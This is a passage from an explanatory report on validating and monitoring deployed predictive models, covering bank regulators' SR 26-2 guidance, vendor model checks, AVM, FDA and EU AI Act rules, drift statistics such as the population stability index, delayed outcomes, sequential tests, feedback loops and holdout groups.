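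The score measures how carefully a team builds and runs its model, not whether the model is good enough for its purpose. It also gives every test within a group equal weight, although a missing privacy check may matter far more than a slow process for adding inputs. A company should therefore use the checklist alongside an acceptance criterion.

Google's TFX platform now runs many of the checklist's tests automatically. Even in 2017, a hypothetical system that followed TFX's standard recommendations scored as "reasonably tested". Google's *Production ML systems*, a current training course, keeps many of the same checks. It advises teams to compare each new version with both the previous version and a fixed threshold. The fixed threshold catches slow declines that the comparison with the previous version can miss. If a company allows each release to be up to 0.5 points less accurate than the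 last, accuracy can fall 5 points over ten releases without failing that comparison.

### Independent challenge in banks

Someone still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. American bank regulators have thought about this more than most, because banks have long used models to set credit terms and estimate losses. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued SR 26-2, which replaced their 2011 guidance on models. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

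The guidance divides validation into three parts. To review conceptual soundness, reviewers judge whether the model's design, data and assumptions make sense. For an AVM, they might ask why the asking price is an input if the bank plans to value homes that aren't for sale. Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what happened, such as later sale prices. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as customers and markets change.

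Throughout, the guidance calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to criticise it, and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. A consultant hired by the development team may lack independence, while a junior auditor may find a serious fault but have no power to delay the release. The guidance doesn't require a separate department, and under it the quality of the review matters more than the reporting structure. A small company can apply the same idea by requiring approval for the launch from someone whose bonus doesn't depend on it.

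The rigor of the review should depend on how much of the bank's business relies on the model and what the model is for. A model that helps price billions of dollars of mortgages needs far more scrutiny than one that forecasts how busy a branch will be. The guidance also warns banks to consider their models together, because several may share data or assumptions and fail at the same time.

A bank normally validates a model before first using it, but the guidance allows exceptions, such as when there is an urgent business need. The bank should then tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. An exception is sensible if house prices suddenly fall and the old valuation model has become clearly wrong, since an untested replacement may be better. But a temporary exception could become permanent, so the bank should set a date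 to switch the model off if it hasn't passed validation by then.

SR 26-2 is not enforceable in itself, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to a violation of the law or to unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own), on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. A bank that uses a language model to estimate default risks therefore has to work out its own controls. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other two regulators, says the agencies plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including these systems.

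### Checking a vendor's model

Many companies buy their models, and vendors often keep the code and data secret. Under SR 26-2, a bank should still validate a model it buys, either itself or through an outside party. The bank should understand the model's design, development data and performance, and keep comparing its output with real outcomes.

A buyer can do much of an independent review without seeing the code. It can ask the vendor for the definition of the outcome, the dates and sources of the training data, and results for each important group of cases. It can then run the model on its own recent cases, choosing those whose outcomes came after the model was finished so that the vendor can't have used them in training. It can also change one input at a time, such as a home's floor area, to check whether the estimates respond sensibly. Hospitals found the weaknesses of Epic's first sepsis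 model by comparing its scores with their own records.

Output tests are less useful for predicting how the model will behave in conditions that the buyer's records don't cover. To predict that, the buyer needs to know something about the model's design, and a vendor's refusal to discuss it is a reason to limit the model's use. The contract should also require the vendor to give notice before changing the model. Otherwise the buyer may validate one version and use another.

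### Binding rules in the United States and Europe

The American rule on AVMs in mortgage lending, in force since October 2025, is binding, unlike SR 26-2. But its five standards set no numerical limit on error, and it lets each lender design controls to suit its size and the risk of its transactions. Two lenders could therefore both comply while accepting very different error rates.

The Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024) explains how the regulators arrived at this. They received roughly 50 responses to their proposal, and most of those that addressed its flexibility supported it. Some commenters argued that the rule should apply to AVM vendors, because lenders don't control how the models are built. The regulators replied that the underlying law covers lenders and issuers of mortgage-backed securities, and that these firms can work with their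 vendors to comply. They also accepted that outside testing organisations could help, but didn't require lenders to use one.

For medical software, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application when a company significantly changes an authorised device, which is a poor fit for models that need regular retraining. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, a company can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, the risks they could create, how the company will test each change, and the results each must achieve. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

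The FDA therefore doesn't need to set one accuracy figure for all devices. The company proposes limits that suit its product, the agency examines them, and the company then has to keep to them. These limits are close to an acceptance criterion with legal force. This approach requires a regulator with the time and expertise to examine each product, and it covers only software that counts as a medical device.

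The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to have a level of accuracy appropriate to their purpose, but it doesn't set a minimum figure. Providers must state the level of accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. These duties don't apply yet because an amendment postponed them, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as scoring people's creditworthiness, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

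### Flexible principles or fixed requirements

The case for flexible principles is that the right standard depends on the use. A median error of 7% is acceptable on a property website but could ruin a company that buys houses, so a single limit would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. Fixed limits also become outdated as models improve, and companies can meet them without improving their models. If the law required 85% of estimates to fall within 10% of the sale price, a vendor could comply by declining to value rural homes. Detailed rules also cost small lenders more per loan because they have fewer loans to spread the cost over.

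The case for fixed requirements is that flexible ones depend on the company's willingness to stop its own product. A manager with a launch date to meet can interpret "a high level of confidence" very loosely. Borrowers and patients bear much of the harm from a bad model but have no say in the standard the company sets. Fixed requirements also let buyers compare products and make it easier for a regulator to prove a violation.

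The objections to fixed rules are strongest against a universal accuracy figure, which none of the four regimes has, and much weaker against rules about how to measure accuracy and who must approve the result. Regulators could require every AVM vendor to be tested on homes not yet listed for sale, and to report the share of homes it declines to value, without deciding how much error a lender may accept. Some checks can also apply to every model of a given type, such as Florida's requirement that a hurricane model must not predict higher losses for stronger buildings.

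Flexible principles work best where the company itself loses money from its model's errors and finds out about them quickly. A retailer that recommends the wrong coats will see its sales fall. A lender that sells its mortgages to investors may never lose money on an inflated valuation, so there is a stronger case for making it commit to a limit in advance and letting an outsider check the results.

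## Monitoring after release

A model that was good enough at release can become less accurate as customers, markets and data feeds change, so the company has to keep checking it. The most useful evidence is usually the last to become available.

| Signal | What to check | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Input quality | Missing or impossible values, stale data feeds | Within minutes |
| Input drift | Whether the mix of cases has changed | Hours or days, once there are enough cases |
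| Output drift | The average score, the share of cases above the threshold | Hours or days |
| Calibration and accuracy | Predictions against outcomes | Days for sepsis, months for a house sale, sometimes years for a loan |
| Business effect | Losses, complaints or patients' health, ideally compared with a group that doesn't use the model | Weeks to years |

The quick checks are good at catching breakdowns. If floor areas start arriving in square metres instead of square feet, a property website can stop showing estimates before many people see them. If a sepsis model that normally flags 14% of stays flags 25% one week, the hospital should find out why, although the cause may be a flu outbreak.

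### The population stability index

Lenders have long measured drift with the population stability index (PSI). The company sorts cases into groups and compares each group's current share, p, with its share in older reference data, q. It then adds up this quantity over all the groups:

(p − q) × ln(p ÷ q)

Suppose the homes that an AVM values move from 50% city, 30% suburban and 20% rural to 40%, 30% and 30%.

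| Group | Before | Now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| Suburban | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Rural | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
| Total | | | 0.063 |

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, so this one would not trigger a warning. The threshold for a serious change varies. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives 0.25, while *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, uses 0.2.

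These cutoffs don't depend on the number of cases or groups. When the reference data set is large, chance produces an average PSI of roughly the number of groups minus one, divided by the number of recent cases. For three groups and 10,000 recent homes, that average is 0.0002, so a PSI of 0.063 reflects a real change even though it is below the warning level. For ten groups and 50 cases, the average is 0.18, so false alarms are likely.

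Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested drift detectors on daily batches of census data. When the data did not change, the population stability index (PSI), with ten groups and a cutoff of 0.2, raised false alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50 cases, on 29 days with 100 cases, and on fewer than two with 200. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days at every batch size. It also detected up to 90% of the days on which Singh had shifted people's ages. Maximum mean discrepancy, another method, also raised few false alarms, but only because it detected almost nothing.

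The PSI also becomes infinite if a group is empty in one of the two periods. The Jensen–Shannon distance, which Fernández-Narro and colleagues use, avoids this because it always lies between 0 and 1. A company that keeps the PSI can use the standard errors in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) to check whether a change is larger than chance would produce.

### Harmless drift and hidden harm

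Input drift may not raise a model's error rate. In the AVM example, the shift towards rural homes gives a PSI of 0.063 whatever the model's error rates are. If the AVM makes large errors on 10% of homes in every group, its overall rate of large errors stays at 10% after the shift. If it makes them on 5% of city homes, 10% of suburban homes and 20% of rural homes, the overall rate rises from 9.5% to 11%.

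A harmful change can also leave the inputs untouched. When mortgage rates rise and the same houses sell for less, the PSI stays at zero if the mortgage rate isn't among the AVM's inputs. In medicine, a new treatment can change how a disease progresses in patients whose records look just like those of earlier patients.

Leest and colleagues illustrate that the size of a shift is a poor guide to its harm. They added five faults to 12 weeks of data from the music service mentioned earlier, where a model predicts which subscribers will leave. In week 6, many user profiles failed to load, but fixing this would have improved predictions very little. Correcting a change in how the software recorded payment types would have helped more. In week 12, updating old listening figures would have lowered the model's F1 score, a measure that combines sensitivity and PPV.

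A company should treat a drift alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof that the model needs retraining. Some newer methods are designed to ignore harmless drift. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), for example, proposes tracking how much models disagree with each other on new cases.

### Delayed outcomes

The music service predicts whether a user will renew a week before the subscription expires, then waits until 30 days after expiry to see whether they did. At 1,000 predictions a day, it would make 37,000 before learning whether the first was right. Banks might not confirm a fraud until a customer disputes the charge.

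Early outcomes are also unrepresentative. Suppose 8% of a lender's borrowers default within two years, but only 2% default within six months. If the lender counts all the loans it made in the past six months, it will find that fewer than 2% have defaulted and may conclude that its model overstates risk. Counting only finished loans doesn't solve this, because a recent loan has finished only if the borrower defaulted or repaid early. Similarly, the first sale prices come from homes that sold quickly, which are probably easier to value.

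Comparing groups of loans at the same age is better. Suppose 100 of 5,000 borrowers from 2025 defaulted within six months of taking out their loans, compared with 150 of 5,000 from 2026. The difference of 50 is about three standard errors, so the lender has a clear warning 18 months before the two-year results. If the model predicted the same risk for both groups, it probably doesn't account for whatever raised the default rate.

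Companies can also use an early substitute for the outcome, such as a missed payment for a loan default, or the agreed price of a house before the sale completes. They should first use old cases to check that the substitute predicted the outcome, and keep checking, because the connection can change. If a lender starts letting struggling borrowers skip payments, missed payments will fall, but the risk of default may not.

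A company can sometimes pay experts for the correct answers it needs to check a model's predictions. A radiologist can label today's X-rays, and an appraiser can value 100 randomly chosen homes each month. But if the model predicts loan defaults, the company has to wait to see which borrowers default.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

The simplest way to estimate accuracy when outcomes are unknown is to use the model's own confidence. If a calibrated model gives its chosen answers an average probability of 85%, about 85% of them should be right. But models often still assign high probabilities to their answers on unfamiliar cases, where they make more mistakes.

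*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that corrects a model's confidence separately for each answer the model can give. This matters when one answer is rare, because models tend to be overconfident about common answers and underconfident about rare ones. MOVAL also averages several measures of confidence. Li and colleagues tested it on six tasks with photographs and medical scans, in 6,572 settings.

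On the three image classification tasks, MOVAL's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.1 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. Its sensitivity estimates were off by 15.8 points and its F1 estimates by 14.8. If MOVAL's estimate of a model's sensitivity is 60%, the true figure could easily be 45% or 75%.

A small set of labelled cases can work as well as MOVAL. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, checking 100 random cases by hand gives an estimate that is off by about 3 percentage points on average. If its true sensitivity is 60%, six or seven cases with the condition are enough to match MOVAL, though finding them may mean labelling more than 100 cases when the condition is rare. MOVAL is therefore most useful where labels are very expensive or a company has to monitor many sites. Li and colleagues designed it mainly for changes such as a new scanner, not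 for new kinds of patient, and recommend checking it against a small labelled sample when the shift is severe.

Counterfactual model testing, the method of Leest and colleagues, works with tables of data and uses what the company knows about its own software:

1. Take older cases whose outcomes are known.
2. Damage their inputs in the way that the software's logs show today's inputs are damaged, for example by deleting the same share of ages.
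3. Give more weight to the older cases that most resemble today's customers.
4. Run the model on these cases and score it against the known outcomes.

Repeating the test with one fault repaired gives an estimate of how much that repair would help.

Both the damage and the weighting are necessary. In a simulation where subscribers really listened less, weighting alone estimated the F1 score to within 0.01. When a software fault instead set half of the users' listening to zero, weighting alone was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming that nothing had changed, because it treated active users with missing records as if they were losing interest.

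Across 12 data sets with simulated missing values, the full method's estimates of accuracy were off by 1.7 points on average, compared with 2.6 for weighting alone and 3.4 for assuming no change. However, assuming no change gave the best estimate of a loan-default model's F1 score when values were missing. The method also relied on the researchers' knowledge of which faults they had introduced, whereas a company would first have to find the faults. In the 12-week simulation, the method missed a sharp fall in the model's F1 score in week 8, when the share of users leaving nearly doubled from the week before.

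A method that uses only the inputs can't always estimate outcomes accurately. Suppose a model gives 1,000 borrowers a 10% risk of default. 100 of them might default, or 200 might if a large employer closes. The inputs and the model's scores on the day of the prediction are the same in both cases, so the method must give the same estimate for both and will be wrong by at least 50 defaults in at least one. To do better, the company needs outcomes or outside knowledge, such as news of the closure.

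### False alarms from repeated checks

Even when a company has outcome data, checking it too often can produce false alarms, as in an A/B test. With 20 independent checks at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The company could run each check at a level of 0.25% to keep that chance below 5%, but it would then miss more real changes and have to decide in advance how many checks it will ever make.

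Sequential tests solve this by limiting the chance of a false alarm, however often anyone looks. They work like a series of bets. Suppose a model gives each patient a 10% risk of some outcome, and the hospital worries that the true risk has risen to 20%. The hospital starts with an imaginary $1, which it doubles (0.20 ÷ 0.10) each time a patient has the outcome and multiplies by about 0.89 (0.80 ÷ 0.90) each time a patient doesn't.

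If the risk is still 10%, the bets are fair, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.89 = 1. Someone who makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. The hospital can therefore check its total after every patient and raise an alarm at $20, and the chance of a false alarm over the model's whole life is at most 5%. If the true risk is 20%, the total reaches $20 after about 70 patients on average.

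Farran uses this idea to monitor calibration without guessing what the change will be. The method, PITMonitor, records where each outcome falls within the model's forecast range and bets that the pattern of these positions will change. Farran tested it on 10,000 simulated data streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after. It raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the streams and detected the change in the other 96.2%. Detection took an average of 77 cases after an abrupt change, 189 after a gradual one, and 1,919 when the change began in one part of the data and spread.

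Four of the seven standard detectors in the comparison raised false alarms in about 90% or more of the streams, although Farran ran them all with default settings and tuning might have helped. Another standard detector, ADWIN, outperformed PITMonitor, with 0.9% false alarms and a delay of 27 cases after the abrupt change. However, ADWIN doesn't guarantee a limit on false alarms in longer streams, so a company has to choose between ADWIN's faster detection and PITMonitor's firm limit. PITMonitor detects only changes, so it can raise an alarm when calibration improves and doesn't flag a model that was badly calibrated from the start. It may also be slow to react after a long stable period.

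A company with few real outcomes can supplement them with estimated ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to estimate outcomes for the many cases that lack them, then uses the few real outcomes to correct for that model's mistakes. Suppose the deployed model has an 8% error rate on the cases without real outcomes, measured against the estimates. On the cases with real outcomes, its error rate is 7% measured against the estimates but 10% measured against the real outcomes. Adding the 3-point difference to 8% gives an estimated error rate of 11%. The correction prevents bias even if the second model is bad, and the estimate is more precise if that model is good.

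In a test on images, with one real label and 15 unlabelled images at each step, the error rate passed the permitted limit at step 600. The method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about 800 for a method that used only the real labels. A method that used only unlabelled images never raised one. For a language model answering questions, the error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the first two methods raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530, respectively. The gains are modest, and Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. Allowing a smaller chance would lengthen the delays.

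The method also tracks the average error since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a recent failure. If the error rate is 5% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 15%, the average takes another 1,000 steps to reach 10%. A company can restart the average every few months, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

### When predictions change outcomes

When people act on a model's predictions, the outcomes can mislead a company about how accurate the model is. As with the sepsis alerts described earlier, successful treatment can make a model appear to overstate risk. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* that this also makes the model hard to recalibrate.

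Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% risk of an event, and the model's alert leads to treatment that halves it. Only 20 have the event, so the model appears to overstate the risk twofold. If the hospital recalibrates the model to predict 20%, and doctors treat only patients above 30%, the next 100 such patients go untreated and 40 have the event.

Feedback can also make a harmful model look accurate. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that denies an artificial lung to anyone with a predicted chance of survival below 10%. The model predicts 9% for a type of patient who might benefit, so the hospital withholds the treatment and the patients die. After retraining on these deaths, the model predicts 0%. Lending may work similarly, because charging risky borrowers more interest can make them more likely to default.

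A company can test for such effects by assigning predictions at random and comparing the outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, derive how many cases this takes. If the outcome rate is a after one prediction and b after the other, each group needs about

3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] ÷ [2(a − b)²]

A test with about 1,900 cases per group has only about an even chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 12%. An 80% chance takes roughly twice as many cases. Acting on random predictions is acceptable for product recommendations but usually not for loans or medical care.

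Records of what staff did are easier to collect as evidence. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking whether clinicians respond to alerts, how quickly, and with what treatment. If fewer flagged patients fall ill but staff mostly ignore the alerts, prevention is an unlikely explanation.

These records also allow a statistical correction. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023), which uses hospital readmission as its example, warns that AUC and accuracy are biased after release unless testers adjust for each patient's chance of treatment. If doctors treat 80% of patients of a certain type, each untreated one can count as five. But the correction is wrong if doctors chose whom to treat for reasons missing from the records, and it can't be used if they treated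 everyone.

A holdout group avoids these problems. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes withholding the score from a random group of patients, who receive the best care available without it. The company then retrains the model on this group. The paper's example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. If doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, a model retrained on those women will underestimate the risk.

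The ethical objection to a holdout group is that the women in it lose the benefit of the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that without such a group the score becomes inaccurate for everyone. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the total cost grows more slowly than the population, so eight times as many patients means only about four times the cost. That is a good argument about totals, but it doesn't settle what a hospital owes the patients it leaves out. The argument is weakest when a trial has already shown that an alert saves lives.

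The holdout group also has to be large enough. If 5% of patients have the outcome, a group of 200 will contain only about ten cases, and collecting 100 cases takes about 2,000 patients. Holdout groups are often easier to accept in commerce. Suppose a bank blocks 10,000 suspicious payments a month, averaging $200 each, of which 30% are fraudulent. Letting a random 1% through would cost about $6,000 a month in fraud, and the bank would learn how often its model is right.

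### Responses decided in advance

A company should decide before release what it will do about each kind of failure, just as it sets its acceptance criterion in advance.

| Finding | Response | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The model ranks cases well, but its probabilities are too high or too low | Recalibrate | Treatment or other action may have changed the outcomes |
| The relation between inputs and outcome has changed | Retrain on recent cases | There may be too few recent cases, and the new model needs its own test |
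| Errors are concentrated in one region or group | Restrict use | Someone has to handle the excluded cases |
| A new version does worse than the old one | Roll back | The old version may have faults of its own |
| No version meets the acceptance criterion | Retire the model | Staff may have forgotten how to work without it |

Rolling back works only if the new version caused the problem. If house prices have fallen, the previous AVM was probably trained on even older prices and will do no better.

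The plan should name who makes the decision and set thresholds for investigating the model and for stopping its use. For example, a lender could stop using an AVM in any county where the upper end of the 95% interval for P10, the share of estimates within 10% of the sale price, is below 75%. If 130 of 200 estimates (65%) are that close, the interval runs from 58% to 72% and the lender stops. If 144 are (72%), it runs from 66% to 78%, so the lender investigates and sends more homes to appraisers in the meantime. A lender that checks every week should use a sequential test instead. Missing data can justify stopping before outcomes are known. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's reproductive health, recommends suspending a system whenever a required input is unavailable.

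When a supplier changes its model, the buyer should repeat its acceptance test on recent cases before switching to the new version. It should also set the decision threshold again, because a score of 30 may correspond to a different risk in the new version.

Suppliers may also change a model without telling anyone, even if the contract requires notice. To detect this, a buyer can save 200 inputs and send them to the model every week. If the model normally gives the same answer to the same input, any difference means something has changed. A language model's answers may vary between runs, so the buyer should first measure the usual variation. This comparison can't show whether the new version is better or worse. If the answers change, the buyer should therefore go back to checking cases by hand until the new version has passed the acceptance test.
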